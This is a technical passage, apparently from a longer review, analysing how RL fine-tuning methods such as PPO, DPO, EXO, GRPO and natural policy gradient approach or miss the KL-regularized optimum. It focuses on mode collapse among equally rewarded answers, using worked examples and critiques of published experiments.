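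Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the twists. Errors in the twists waste samples, but the final weights use the actual reward, so the estimate of Z remains correct on average. They used the method to draw undesirable outputs from a pretrained model, write reviews with varied sentiment and fill in missing text. The K answers from one run often begin with the same copied text, so a researcher measuring the optimum's diversity should combine many separate runs.

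SMC can also bound log Z from above and below. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate of Z is too low on average, so ordinary runs give a lower bound. Zhao and colleagues prove an upper bound for runs in which one of the K answers is an exact sample from the optimum that resampling must preserve. In the running example, log Z is 1.81. Without resampling, the bounds are 1.60 and 1.93 with K = 1, and 1.78 and 1.83 with K = 4. An exact sample may be hard to get for a learned reward model, but the lower bound is useful without one. If it exceeds J(π)/β, the policy is not the optimum, and KL(π, opt) is at least the difference.

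Best-of-n selection draws n answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. It is a common baseline because it uses the same reward without an optimizer. If no two answers tie, its KL divergence from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.86 for n = 128. Best-of-n does not generally sample the optimum, because it depends only on the ranking of the rewards, not on the size of the gaps between them.

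With a 0-or-1 reward and ties broken at random, however, best-of-n on a single prompt is exactly the optimum for some β. It raises the chance of success without changing the relative odds of the correct answers. In the running example, best-of-2 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, which is the optimum for β = 0.56. The same n would correspond to a different β on another prompt.

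### KL-penalized PPO against a constraint target

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, estimated how far the policy was from a target distribution throughout training. (This is a separate paper from the one that presents the KL penalty as Bayesian inference.) They trained GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, to write 40-token texts that satisfy a constraint, such as containing a word from a list of science terms. The target keeps only the reference model's texts that satisfy the constraint and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The KL-regularized optimum approaches this target as β goes to zero, if the reward is 1 for satisfying the constraint and 0 otherwise.

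KL-DPG trains the policy to minimize KL(target, π). It samples texts from an earlier version of the policy and makes a text more likely if the target gives it more probability than the current policy does, and less likely if the target gives it less. It uses the importance weights from each step to update a running average of Z. The current policy replaces the sampling policy whenever it is closer to the target, which should make later estimates more accurate.

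Korbak and colleagues compared KL-DPG with policy gradient without a KL penalty and with KL-penalized PPO. The table gives PPO's results on four constraints. The least KL is the smallest divergence from the reference model at which any policy could satisfy the constraint as often as PPO did. If the reference model satisfies the constraint with probability q and a policy satisfies it with probability s, this minimum is s · log(s/q) + (1 − s) · log( (1 − s)/(1 − q) ), and every KL-regularized optimum attains it.

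| Constraint | Reference rate q | PPO's rate s | KL(PPO, ref) | Least KL for that rate | KL(target, ref) | KL(target, PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science words | 0.06 | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 6.10 |
| Politics words | 0.07 | 1.00 | 5.92 | 2.66 | 2.65 | 8.46 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.17 | 0.98 | 5.98 | 1.64 | 2.06 | 5.70 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.13 | 0.95 | 6.00 | 1.75 | 2.14 | 6.12 |

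The policies trained with PPO diverged from the reference model two to nearly four times as much as was needed for their success rates. A smaller β cannot explain this. For the science list, the optimum's divergence rises to only about 2.8 as β approaches zero, so the trained policy, at 5.88, is not the optimum for any β.

Divergence from the reference model has three parts: the change in the success rate, the reshuffling of probability among successful texts, and the reshuffling among unsuccessful ones. The success rate is essentially 1, so the third part is negligible, and the excess of about 3.1 comes from changing the odds among successful texts, which all have the same reward. The lopsided policy in the earlier example has the same error. Measured by the estimated KL(target, π), the trained policy was also further from the target than the untrained model was on all four constraints.

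However, the PPO runs used a controller that adjusted β to bring the divergence to 6, which explains why every run ended near that value. No optimum for these four constraints has a divergence of 6, so only a suboptimal policy could reach that target. When the divergence was below 6, the controller would have reduced the penalty, leaving little to keep the odds between equally rewarded texts the same as in the reference model. The results are good evidence that PPO missed the optimum in these runs, but they may reflect the controller more than how PPO behaves at a sensible fixed β.

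Evidence that the PPO policies were too narrow is weaker. On the science task, Self-BLEU-5 rose from 0.81 for the reference model to 0.90 for the PPO policy. This score measures overlap between samples, so a higher score means less diversity. Repetition within each text did not change. Texts that all contain a science term may overlap more anyway, and Korbak and colleagues do not report the score for the target itself. The policy trained by policy gradient without a KL penalty collapsed much more clearly. It satisfied the science constraint every time, but its divergence from the reference model was 66.68, its Self-BLEU-5 was 0.97, and its texts became highly repetitive. The objective allowed this collapse but did not require it, because without a penalty it does not determine the relative probabilities of successful texts.

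KL-DPG missed the same target in the opposite way, by staying too close to the reference model. Its improved version satisfied these four constraints only 49% to 60% of the time, whereas the target always satisfies them. Its estimated KL(target, π) was between 1.66 and 2.01, far lower than PPO's.

These distances depend on the estimate of Z. For the two word lists, KL(target, ref) should equal log(1/q), which is 2.81 and 2.66. The estimated divergences are 2.79 and 2.65, which supports the estimate of Z. The method failed on a harder constraint, which required the text to contain the word "WikiLeaks". The reported KL(target, PPO) there is 0.00, although PPO included the word in only 68% of its texts. The target always includes the word, so its divergence from PPO must be at least log(1/0.68), or 0.39. The word is very rare under GPT-2, so this could be the same failure as in the example with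 256 samples.

### Reward–KL frontiers

Most comparisons avoid computing Z by plotting a policy's average reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. The KL-regularized optima for different values of β form the frontier of highest possible reward at each divergence. We can therefore show that a policy is not optimal for any β, without knowing the true frontier, by finding another policy with a higher reward at the same divergence.

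Rafailov and colleagues made this comparison for DPO and PPO. They trained GPT-2 large to continue movie reviews from the IMDb dataset with positive sentiment and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They did 22 runs with several methods and settings, including target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO and values of β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO. They evaluated each policy every 100 training steps.

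DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's reward and DPO trained only on preference pairs derived from it. Errors in a learned reward model therefore cannot explain the gap, and PPO must have fallen short of the optimum. At equal divergence, PPO's KL(π, opt) exceeds DPO's by the gap in reward divided by β. DPO may also be well below the frontier, so this difference is only a lower bound on PPO's KL(π, opt).

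But it does not show whether the PPO policy was too narrow, because policies with the same reward and divergence can have different entropies. The table adds two policies to the running example, both below the frontier.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL from reference | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the frontier | 0.606 | 0.364 | 0.030 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Below it, narrower | 0.723 | 0.247 | 0.030 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
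| Below it, broader | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.030 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

The second and third policies would appear at the same point on the plot. One has moved probability toward the answer that was already common, and the other has evened out the probabilities of two answers that should have stayed at a ratio of 5 to 3. Both changes increase the divergence without increasing the reward. A PPO policy could fall below the frontier by collapsing onto common phrasings, by drifting toward unusual ones, or through noise in its updates.

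*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the IMDb comparison with a new method, EXO. EXO samples several answers from the reference model and computes two distributions over them, one from the policy's log-ratios and the other from the rewards divided by β. It then minimizes the KL divergence of the first from the second. As the number of samples grows, its gradient approaches that of the KL-regularized objective. EXO therefore has the same optimum as PPO, but it trains on samples from the reference model and doesn't need a policy-gradient algorithm.

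At equal divergence, EXO earned a higher reward than both DPO and PPO. PPO and one version of EXO used the same learned reward model, so this is evidence that PPO's lower reward came from its optimizer. However, the plot shows the true reward, and the optimum for an imperfect reward model may not lie on the true reward's frontier. The PPO runs trained on the true reward in the DPO experiments are a cleaner test.

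Ji and colleagues also compared PPO with best-of-128 on summarizing Reddit posts, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. According to the reward model, PPO's summaries beat the ones human annotators had preferred 58.3% of the time, compared with 75.8% for best-of-128 and 76.4% for EXO. PPO therefore missed reward that best-of-128 could obtain at a divergence of at most 3.86. But these win rates are reported without PPO's own divergence, so we can't tell from them where PPO lies relative to the frontier.

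*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) found that PPO performed about as well as KLQ, a method that estimates the value of each possible next token. KLQ writes that value as β times the token's log-ratio to the reference model, plus a learned value for the text so far. Its policy is therefore always the KL-regularized optimum for its current value estimates, and training improves those estimates. On summarization and dialogue with Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, the two methods had nearly the same frontiers. Brown and colleagues attribute most of the differences to noise and describe the experiments as preliminary.

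Matching frontiers don't show that either method reached the optimum, because KLQ and PPO are closely related and could easily fall short by similar amounts. The paper proves that idealized KLQ updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO that penalizes KL divergence from the previous policy instead of clipping ratios. The experiments used PPO's default settings from a public library, which earlier users had tuned for PPO, so the comparison may also understate what KLQ can do.

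The KLQ results also suggest that policies with equal reward and divergence can still differ in other ways. A language model judge preferred KLQ's answers to PPO's on both tasks at every penalty strength tested. With only 32 prompts per task, the confidence intervals were wide, and the judge rated quality, not diversity. If the preference is real, though, the two methods found different policies with nearly the same frontier between reward and divergence.

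### Density ratios on movie reviews

Ji and colleagues compared trained policies with the optimum more directly, using one IMDb prompt. They sampled 256 continuations from the reference model and used importance weighting to estimate by what factor the optimum would raise or lower each one's probability. They did the same for policies trained with DPO and EXO on preference pairs, then smoothed these factors and plotted them against the continuations' log-probability under the reference model.

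The EXO policy closely matched the optimum where the reference model's probability was high. The DPO policy gave too much probability to continuations that the reference model rarely produces. A policy can therefore miss the KL-regularized optimum by being too broad rather than too concentrated on common answers, even when its training method was derived from the formula for that optimum.

Their explanation is that a generalized form of DPO with many samples minimizes KL(opt, π), while EXO minimizes KL(π, opt). Minimizing KL(opt, π) spreads a policy across all the optimum's peaks if the policy is too limited to represent them separately. GX-Chen and colleagues consider that assumption less suitable for large models. The generalized result also requires many answers with graded rewards, whereas the plotted DPO policy learned from pairs of answers with a single preference label. The policy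 may instead overweight the tail because it had too little data about rare continuations.

The plot could miss a collapsed policy because Ji and colleagues rescale each policy's ratios over the 256 sampled continuations, which removes any information about how much of the policy's total probability those continuations represent. A policy that gives 99% of its probability to one sentence absent from the sample, and divides the remaining 1% as the optimum would, would match the optimum perfectly after rescaling. Samples from the trained policy would quickly reveal the problem, so a test for collapse should draw from both distributions. The plot also omits PPO, so it provides no evidence about whether PPO policies overweight common answers.

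### Entropy at equal reward

None of these studies compares PPO's entropy with the optimum's at equal reward or equal divergence. The central claim, that PPO policies are narrower than the optimum, needs that comparison. The frontiers show that PPO can miss the optimum, but they don't measure concentration, and they come from models of about a billion parameters or fewer, below the scale of current models.

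The measurement itself is straightforward once samples from the optimum are available. The optimum's entropy is

H(opt) = log Z − E[ r(y) ]/β − E[ log ref(y) ],

with both averages over answers drawn from the optimum. In the running example this gives 1.81 − 1.93 + 0.91, or about 0.78. The policy's own entropy is the average of −log π(y) over its samples.

When the optimum is computed with the β from training, its difference in entropy from the policy measures all of the excess concentration. Choosing the β at which the optimum has the same average reward as the policy removes the part that comes from weighting reward too heavily. The steep policy from the earlier example would then show no excess, but the lopsided policy would still be far too narrow. For runs with no penalty or a changing one, the comparison at equal reward is usually the only practical option.

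RLVR allows a simpler version of the test, which needs neither Z nor a separate measure of diversity. The optimum keeps the reference odds among correct answers, so a researcher can collect correct solutions to one problem from the reference model and the trained policy, then compare the entropy of each model's distribution over correct solutions. For the reference model, this entropy is the average of −log ref(y) over its correct solutions, plus log q. For the trained policy, it is the average of −log π(y) over its correct solutions, plus log s.

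The number of samples needed depends on how often the reference model succeeds. If it solves a problem once in 100 tries, collecting 100 correct solutions takes about 10,000 samples. That is practical for a moderate set of problems, but not for problems the reference model almost never solves. The test would therefore be most reliable on problems the reference model has a reasonable chance of solving.

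## Softmax policy gradients and ties between equally good answers

At the KL-regularized optimum, two answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference policy, so any change in those odds during training comes from the optimizer. In a small enough policy, we can calculate that change exactly. The simplest policy-gradient rule shifts the odds toward the answer that was already more likely, even with exact gradients and tiny steps.

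### How the likelier answer gains

A softmax policy assigns each answer y a number θ(y), called its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

π(y) = exp( θ(y) ) / S, with S = Σ exp( θ(y) ).

A language model's output layer does this for the next token. Here each whole answer has its own logit, so answers affect each other only through the normalization. Without a KL penalty, the objective is the average reward r̄ = Σ π(y) · r(y). Raising θ(y) moves probability to y from every other answer z at the rate π(y) · π(z). Adding up the effects on the average reward gives the gradient, so under exact gradient ascent with tiny steps

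dθ(y)/dt = π(y) · ( r(y) − r̄ ).

Each logit therefore changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

In the running example, A, B and C start with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the average reward is 0.8. A and B both have an advantage of 0.2, but A's logit rises at a rate of 0.10 and B's at only 0.06, because A is more likely. C's logit falls at a rate of 0.16.

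To see where this leads, consider exp(−θA). Its rate of change is

−exp(−θA) · π(A) · π(C) = −π(C)/S,

because the advantage of a correct answer equals π(C), and exp(−θA) · π(A) equals 1/S. The same calculation for B also gives −π(C)/S. Since both quantities fall at the same rate, exp(−θA) − exp(−θB) stays constant throughout training.

If the starting logits are the logarithms of the reference probabilities, exp(−θA) starts at 2 and exp(−θB) at 3.33. If u is the current value of exp(−θA), the odds of A to B are 1 + 4/(3u), which grow as u falls. The sum of the three logits stays constant because their rates of change add up to zero. C's probability can therefore approach zero only if a correct answer's logit grows without limit. That answer is A, because exp(−θB) stays above 1.33. So u approaches zero, and so does B's probability.

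Because the sum is constant, we also have exp(θC) = 0.03 · u · (u + 4/3), so we can compute the policy from u at any point in training.

| Training time | Expected reward | A | B | Odds of A to B | Policy's entropy | Optimum's entropy at equal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 1.67 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 12.8 | 0.953 | 0.667 | 0.286 | 2.3 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 108 | 0.9943 | 0.817 | 0.178 | 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
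| 773 | 0.9993 | 0.915 | 0.084 | 10.9 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

The KL-regularized optimum with the same expected reward has odds of 1.67 in every row, so the entire gap between the last two columns is excess concentration. Although B is correct and always has a positive advantage, its probability peaks at about 0.31, when the average reward is 0.88, and then declines.

The drift is slow in this example. The odds eventually grow with the square root of training time, and B falls below 1% only when C's probability is about 7 in a million. But the policy starts with an 80% success rate. The next table gives the odds at an expected reward of 0.953 for policies that start with the same 5 to 3 odds but different success rates and numbers of wrong answers.

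| Reference success rate | One wrong answer | Wrong answers too many to count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.008 | 28 | 2,700 |

On the hard prompt in the second row, A starts with probability 0.005 and B with 0.003. While nearly all answers are wrong, exp(−θA) falls from 200 and exp(−θB) from 333, both by about one per unit of time. A's probability rises sharply shortly before time 200, when exp(−θB) is still above 133 and B's weight has little more than doubled. If there are many wrong answers, each one's logit hardly moves, so A's weight has to grow much more before the reward reaches 0.953. A reference policy's modest preference can therefore become near-certainty on a hard prompt well before training is complete. In a real language model, answers share tokens and parameters, so these figures don't carry over directly, but they are a reason to look for excess concentration on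 hard prompts first.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the same drift in a controlled run of GRPO on a softmax policy with three correct outputs. The log-odds between the dominant and minority correct outputs grew during training, and the probability eventually concentrated on the output the policy had initially preferred. With one prompt and a very large group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies the speed of every logit by the same factor, so the odds at each level of reward match those calculated here.

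The paper attributes the drift to the likelier answer being sampled more often and so receiving more updates, but this is only part of the cause when the baseline is the average reward. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) shows that the size of a single-sample update is proportional to √(1 − 2P + C), where P is the sampled answer's probability and C is the sum of all squared probabilities. At the start of the running example, a sample of B moves the logits by 0.88 per unit of advantage, compared with 0.62 for A. These larger steps nearly make up for B's fewer samples. Most of the drift comes from samples of the wrong answer. Each one lowers that answer's logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so A gains more than B. These samples account for four-fifths of the initial growth in the log-odds of A over B, and in general for a fraction equal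 to the current success rate.

### Natural policy gradient

The ordinary gradient finds the direction that increases reward most for a given change in the logits. Natural policy gradient measures the change by how much the policy itself moves, using a local approximation to the KL divergence. For a softmax policy with one logit per answer, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, give the resulting update, which in continuous time is

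dθ(y)/dt = r(y).

Without the probability factor, A and B rise at the same rate, so their odds stay at 5 to 3. After time t, every reference probability has been multiplied by exp(t · r(y)), which gives the KL-regularized optimum for β = 1/t. Stopping at t = 2 gives exactly the optimum for β = 0.5 from the running example, even though the objective has no KL penalty.

Natural gradient is also faster here, reaching an expected reward of 0.9993 at time 5.8, compared with time 773 for the ordinary gradient. Mei and colleagues prove that, assuming a single best answer, the gap to the best reward shrinks exponentially with natural gradient but only in proportion to 1/t with the ordinary gradient.

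*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that natural gradient matches the KL-regularized optimum in problems with a sequence of decisions, which are more relevant to a model that writes token by token. When several policies are optimal, natural gradient converges to the one closest to the starting policy. If the starting policy is uniform, this is the optimal policy with the highest entropy. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) studies the same bias towards high entropy in natural actor-critic methods, which learn value estimates along with the policy.

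Both rules maximize the same average reward, which does not depend on how probability is split between A and B. The policy loses B under the ordinary gradient because of the path the updates take through the space of policies.

The result above does not show that common training methods preserve ties. PPO, for example, takes ordinary gradient steps on a clipped objective, so the result does not apply to it, even though researchers often describe PPO as a practical version of natural gradient. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) describes an intermediate method, NeuRD, which removes the probability factor at the logits and then passes the update through the network as usual. With a separate logit for each answer, this gives the multiplicative update exactly. In a network with shared parameters, updates for one answer can still change the odds of others.

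### Sampling noise and early commitment

If A and B start with exactly equal probabilities, the exact ordinary gradient keeps them equal, but a training run samples answers, and the samples break the tie. Suppose A and B each have probability 0.4 and C has 0.2. With the average reward as the baseline, a sample of A raises A's logit by 0.12 times the learning rate and lowers B's by 0.08 times the learning rate. A sample of B does the reverse. Once one answer is more probable than the other, the average update favors it. Averaging over more samples makes the first imbalance smaller but does not bring the policy back to a tie.

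Natural gradient handles ties perfectly with exact gradients but can do much worse with samples. To estimate its update from one sampled answer, the algorithm must divide the reward by that answer's probability. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2022) explains that this division cancels in the ordinary update but remains in NeuRD's, which gives NeuRD higher variance. An answer with a probability of 1% would rarely be sampled, but when it was, its logit would jump by 100 times the reward.

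Sampling can nearly eliminate one of two equally good answers. Suppose A and B are the only answers, each with reward 1 and probability 0.5, and the policy is trained by sampled natural gradient with a step size of 1 and no baseline. If the first sample is A, its logit rises by 2 and its probability rises to 0.88. A second sample of A raises it to 0.96, and a third to 0.985. After the first sample of A, the chance that the policy never samples B again is about 82%, which is the product of the probabilities of drawing A at each later step. If the first sample is B, A has the same chance of never being sampled. Subtracting a baseline of 1, the average reward, would make every update zero and preserve the tie.

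Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied baselines in small choice problems with unequal rewards. They call behavior "committal" when an update makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever it just did, regardless of quality. A low baseline encourages this because even poor choices score above it. In one experiment, the two choices had rewards of 1 and 0 and the baseline was −1. They ran natural gradient 100 times at each of three increasing step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs, respectively, settled on the worse choice.

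High variance is the usual explanation for such failures, so Chung and colleagues compared baselines with equal variance. They used three choices with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and a starting policy that picked the best one only about 0.6% of the time. They shifted the minimum-variance baseline up or down by 0.5, which increases the variance equally either way. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline converged on the second-best choice, while all 15 with the higher baseline found the best. Some runs with the unshifted minimum-variance baseline also got stuck. No runs got stuck when the baseline was the policy's average reward, although that baseline does not minimize variance.

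Mei and colleagues measure the same tendency with a committal rate, which is how quickly a policy would approach certainty if it drew the same answer at every step. Under sampled natural gradient without a baseline, the probability of all other answers would shrink exponentially, so after an early run of identical samples the policy may never draw a different answer. Under the ordinary gradient, that probability would shrink only in proportion to 1/t after t steps, which is slow enough that the policy will eventually sample something else. They prove that sampled natural gradient can converge to any answer, including a bad one, while the ordinary gradient converges in probability to the best answer. Their theorems assume a unique best answer, but the calculation for a repeated answer doesn't depend on how good the alternatives are, so it also applies to ties.

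*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that an average-reward baseline restores convergence to the best policy for sampled natural gradient. The baseline helps by making updates less aggressive, even though the variance remains unbounded. GRPO's baseline gives similar protection when every answer in a group is correct, because all the advantages are then zero and the group produces no update. A policy that already succeeds nearly every time therefore gets few updates that could make the probabilities of its correct answers diverge. But on a hard prompt, a rare correct answer gets a large advantage, and the first one to appear in a batch gains a head start over other correct answers.

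### Turner and Einhorn's change to the advantage

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, attribute mode collapse to the advantage, which they argue lets a policy receive unlimited reinforcement from one kind of event. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. Each update adds the advantage to the sampled word's logit, with the last reward received as the baseline.

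The first "wedding" has an advantage of 1. If the model then samples "party", the reward is 0.5 below the baseline, so the logit for "party" falls by 0.5 and the baseline resets to 0.5. The next "wedding" therefore has an advantage of 0.5, even though its reward is still 1. This cycle can repeat forever, pushing the probability of "wedding" toward 1.

Their alternative, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), replaces the baseline with the learned value of the specific action. The first time the model samples "wedding", the word's logit still rises by 1. Later samples add nothing, because the learned value of "wedding" already equals its reward. The final logits are 1 and 0.5, which give "wedding" a probability of about 62%.

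In this simple setting, ACTDE adds each answer's reward to its starting logit once. The resulting probabilities are proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward), which is the KL-regularized optimum for β = 1. Dividing the rewards by another β would give the optimum for that β. In the running example, ACTDE would end at about 0.57, 0.34 and 0.08, with A and B still in a 5 to 3 ratio. If the rule worked the same way in a neural network, it would avoid both unlimited reinforcement and the drift between tied answers.

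Einhorn tested ACTDE on a three-layer transformer that played an iterated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO immediately learned to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which is the strategy with the highest return. ACTDE kept a mixed strategy, but the ten trials were inconsistent. The policy at first alternated with high probability, then drifted slowly toward either a softmax over returns or a uniform distribution. Results from another reward matrix led Turner and Einhorn to think the uniform distribution was more likely. They also found that the outcome depended on implementation choices, such as whether the code normalized advantages.

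This is weak evidence about excess concentration. PPO collapsed onto the single best strategy, which is the optimum of an objective without a penalty, and the game had no tied best strategies for PPO to choose between. If ACTDE drifts toward uniform play, its policy would also be broader than the KL-regularized optimum.

Commenters on the post objected that the advantage is correctly defined and that the oscillation comes from estimating it with a fixed learning rate. One argued that the broader problem is poor exploration, since the algorithm updates only on what it has tried. Turner replied that ACTDE converges even with a fixed learning rate, although the post says a decaying one would probably stop the unlimited updates in the original rule.

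The exact gradient uses correct value estimates and accounts for every possible answer at every step, yet the log-odds of "wedding" to "party" still grow without limit, at a rate equal to the product of the two probabilities. So the commenters are right that collapse doesn't require oscillating estimates, and Turner and Einhorn are right that reinforcement can continue forever. Better exploration would help a policy that has settled on a worse answer by chance, but poor exploration can't fully explain the loss of tied answers, because B disappears in the running example even with perfect exploration and infinitely small steps.

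Another commenter noted that researchers had used action-dependent baselines before, but only to reduce variance, and had added a correction to keep the optimal policy the same. ACTDE omits this correction because it is meant to change the final policy. Turner later added that empirical evidence had made him think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed when he wrote the post.

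### Inverse probability scaling

Abhijeet Sinha, Sundari Elango and Dianbo Liu make a stronger claim in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They blame the expected-return objective itself and describe collapse as inevitable. Their main theorem is the softmax rule from above, written for the odds of two answers i and j:

d/dt log( π(i)/π(j) ) = π(i) · adv(i) − π(j) · adv(j),

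where adv is the advantage. The theorem is correct, and for equal rewards it does imply that the likelier answer wins.

The paper's broader conclusions don't follow from the theorem. According to the abstract, the log-odds change linearly with the difference in reward, whatever the optimization algorithm. That describes natural gradient, for which the right-hand side is r(i) − r(j) and the odds between equally rewarded answers never change. The theorem has a different right-hand side and applies only to the ordinary gradient. The paper also claims that the odds grow exponentially, but in the running example they grow with the square root of time. An early lead doesn't decide which answer wins when rewards differ, because the exact gradient eventually converges to the best answer. The paper also asserts that the equation holds with KL or entropy regularization, but either one would add terms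 to it.

Their remedy, the division of rewards by current probability mentioned earlier, is called inverse probability scaling (IPS). It treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient, so the logits move at

dθ(y)/dt = r(y) − π(y) · R,

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible answers. In the running example R is 2, so A's logit is initially still, B's rises at 0.4 and C's falls at 0.4. The policy moves toward 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C.

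This rate is also the gradient of Σ r(y) · log π(y), so IPS amounts to maximum-likelihood training on a distribution proportional to reward. It removes the ordinary gradient's bias toward likely answers but discards the reference policy's odds between answers. As with MARA, an improvement could therefore come from correcting the optimizer or from choosing a broader target distribution.

IPS-GRPO estimates each answer's probability by its frequency in the group, with a minimum of ε to prevent extreme weights. The rest of the algorithm is standard GRPO. Sinha and colleagues tested it with Gemma-3 4B Instruct on HypoSpace, a set of problems that each have a known list of valid answers. The model proposes causal graphs, three-dimensional block structures or Boolean expressions that fit some observations, and every valid answer gets a reward of 1. The table shows the share of valid answers that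 appeared in samples from each trained model, averaged over five runs.

| Problem type | IPS-GRPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 43.9% | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Block structures | 90.0% | 31.6% | 26.9% |
| Boolean expressions | 60.7% | 9.5% | 10.7% |

The differences are large, although the conference slides (Sinha, Elango and Liu, *Expected Return causes Mode collapse in RL*) give GRPO 26.9% on block structures instead of 31.6%. The table doesn't include the untrained model, so GRPO's recovery may be low because the reference model was already narrow.

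The gain also depends heavily on the settings. On causal graphs, IPS-GRPO recovered only 17.6% with groups of four, barely more than GRPO's 16.0%. The 43.9% in the table is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and ε. Larger groups did not reliably help. With ε at 0.2, recovery fell from 43.9% to 25.6% when the group size increased from 16 to 32, then rose to 42.2% at 64.

A small grid experiment is better evidence of excess concentration. Two end points had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to the first and 7 to the second. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early in training but ended up choosing the first nearly 100% of the time. If the bonus applied to the entropy of whole paths, the optimal policy would weight all successful paths equally and choose the first end point five times as often as the second, or about 83% of the time. Poor exploration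 can't explain why the policy lost an end point it had already found. IPS-GRPO kept the two at similar frequencies, though it still collapsed onto a few paths to each.

Another grid experiment raises a problem for the paper's explanation. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO and FlowRL both concentrated on one region. Their distance from the reward-proportional target was 0.028, compared with 0.003 for IPS-GRPO. FlowRL's collapse can't be due to the expected-return objective, because FlowRL is a distribution-matching method, and the paper says that flow-based methods target a distribution over outcomes instead of maximizing expected return. In four dimensions, the gap between methods was much smaller, with distances of 0.00052 for GRPO and FlowRL and 0.00037 for IPS-GRPO.

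IPS-GRPO also found more high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, an established method for training chemical language models. On the easier of two design tasks, with a budget of 10,000 evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 unique molecules with a reward above 0.80, while REINVENT found 5,695. Above 0.85, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 and REINVENT found 418. These results support IPS as a search method, but the counts cover a whole run and don't measure how far either final policy was from its optimum.

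Sinha and colleagues note that IPS does not work as a replacement for PPO with a learned critic (a separate model that estimates values), which limits its use in RLHF. Estimating frequencies is also hard for open-ended text, because two answers in a group are almost never identical. Every answer would then have the same estimated probability, and the scaling would have no effect unless the developer first clustered equivalent answers.

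## Coverage collapse and early stopping under a KL penalty

Without a penalty, the ordinary policy gradient moves the odds between two equally good answers away from their reference value, and nothing in the objective brings them back. With a KL penalty, only the reference odds are optimal, so exact gradient ascent on a single prompt returns to them if it runs long enough. But real training stops after a limited number of steps, so it matters how quickly the penalty restores these odds.

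### The running example with a penalty

With the penalty included, each logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times a penalized advantage:

dθ(y)/dt = π(y) · ( g(y) − ḡ ), with g(y) = r(y) − β · log( π(y)/ref(y) ),

where ḡ is the policy's average of g. Training starts at the reference model, where every log-ratio is zero, so the penalty has no effect on the first step. A's logit therefore starts to rise faster than B's, exactly as it does without a penalty, and the odds of A to B immediately exceed 5 to 3.

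The odds cannot return to 5 to 3 while A and B together are less likely than at the optimum. If they did, A and B would have the same log-ratio and therefore the same g, which would be higher than C's. Both would have the same positive advantage, and A's logit would again rise faster than B's because A is more likely.

The table follows the running example at β = 0.5. As before, training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

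| Training time | A | B | C | Mean reward | Odds of A to B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 1.67 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 0.579 | 0.322 | 0.099 | 0.901 | 1.80 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.596 | 0.347 | 0.057 | 0.943 | 1.72 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.601 | 0.359 | 0.040 | 0.960 | 1.68 | 0.80 |
| Optimum | 0.605 | 0.363 | 0.033 | 0.967 | 1.67 | 0.78 |

The odds peak at about 1.80 and then fall toward 5 to 3, while the mean reward rises toward its optimal value. A run stopped at time 6 is therefore too narrow among the correct answers and also short of the optimal reward. The narrowness is not visible from total entropy alone, because the run's entropy is 0.91, higher than the optimum's 0.78. It is visible only when the run is compared with the optimum that has the same mean reward, where β is about 1.2 and the entropy is 0.92.

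At β = 0.5 the drift is too small to matter, but it grows as β falls. The next table shows the policy at time 60, which is 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.2.

| β | Odds of A to B | Mean reward | Optimum's mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.96 | 0.967 |
| 0.05 | 2.3 | 0.99 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 3.6 | 0.99 | above 0.9999 |

At β = 0.05, the odds peak at about 2.4 to 1 near time 36 and stay above 2 to 1 until roughly time 130. At β = 0.001, the policy at time 60 is almost the same as it would be without a penalty.

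Once the wrong answers have nearly disappeared, the correction follows a simple rule. If x is the log-odds of A to B minus its reference value,

dx/dt = −2β · π(A) · π(B) · x.

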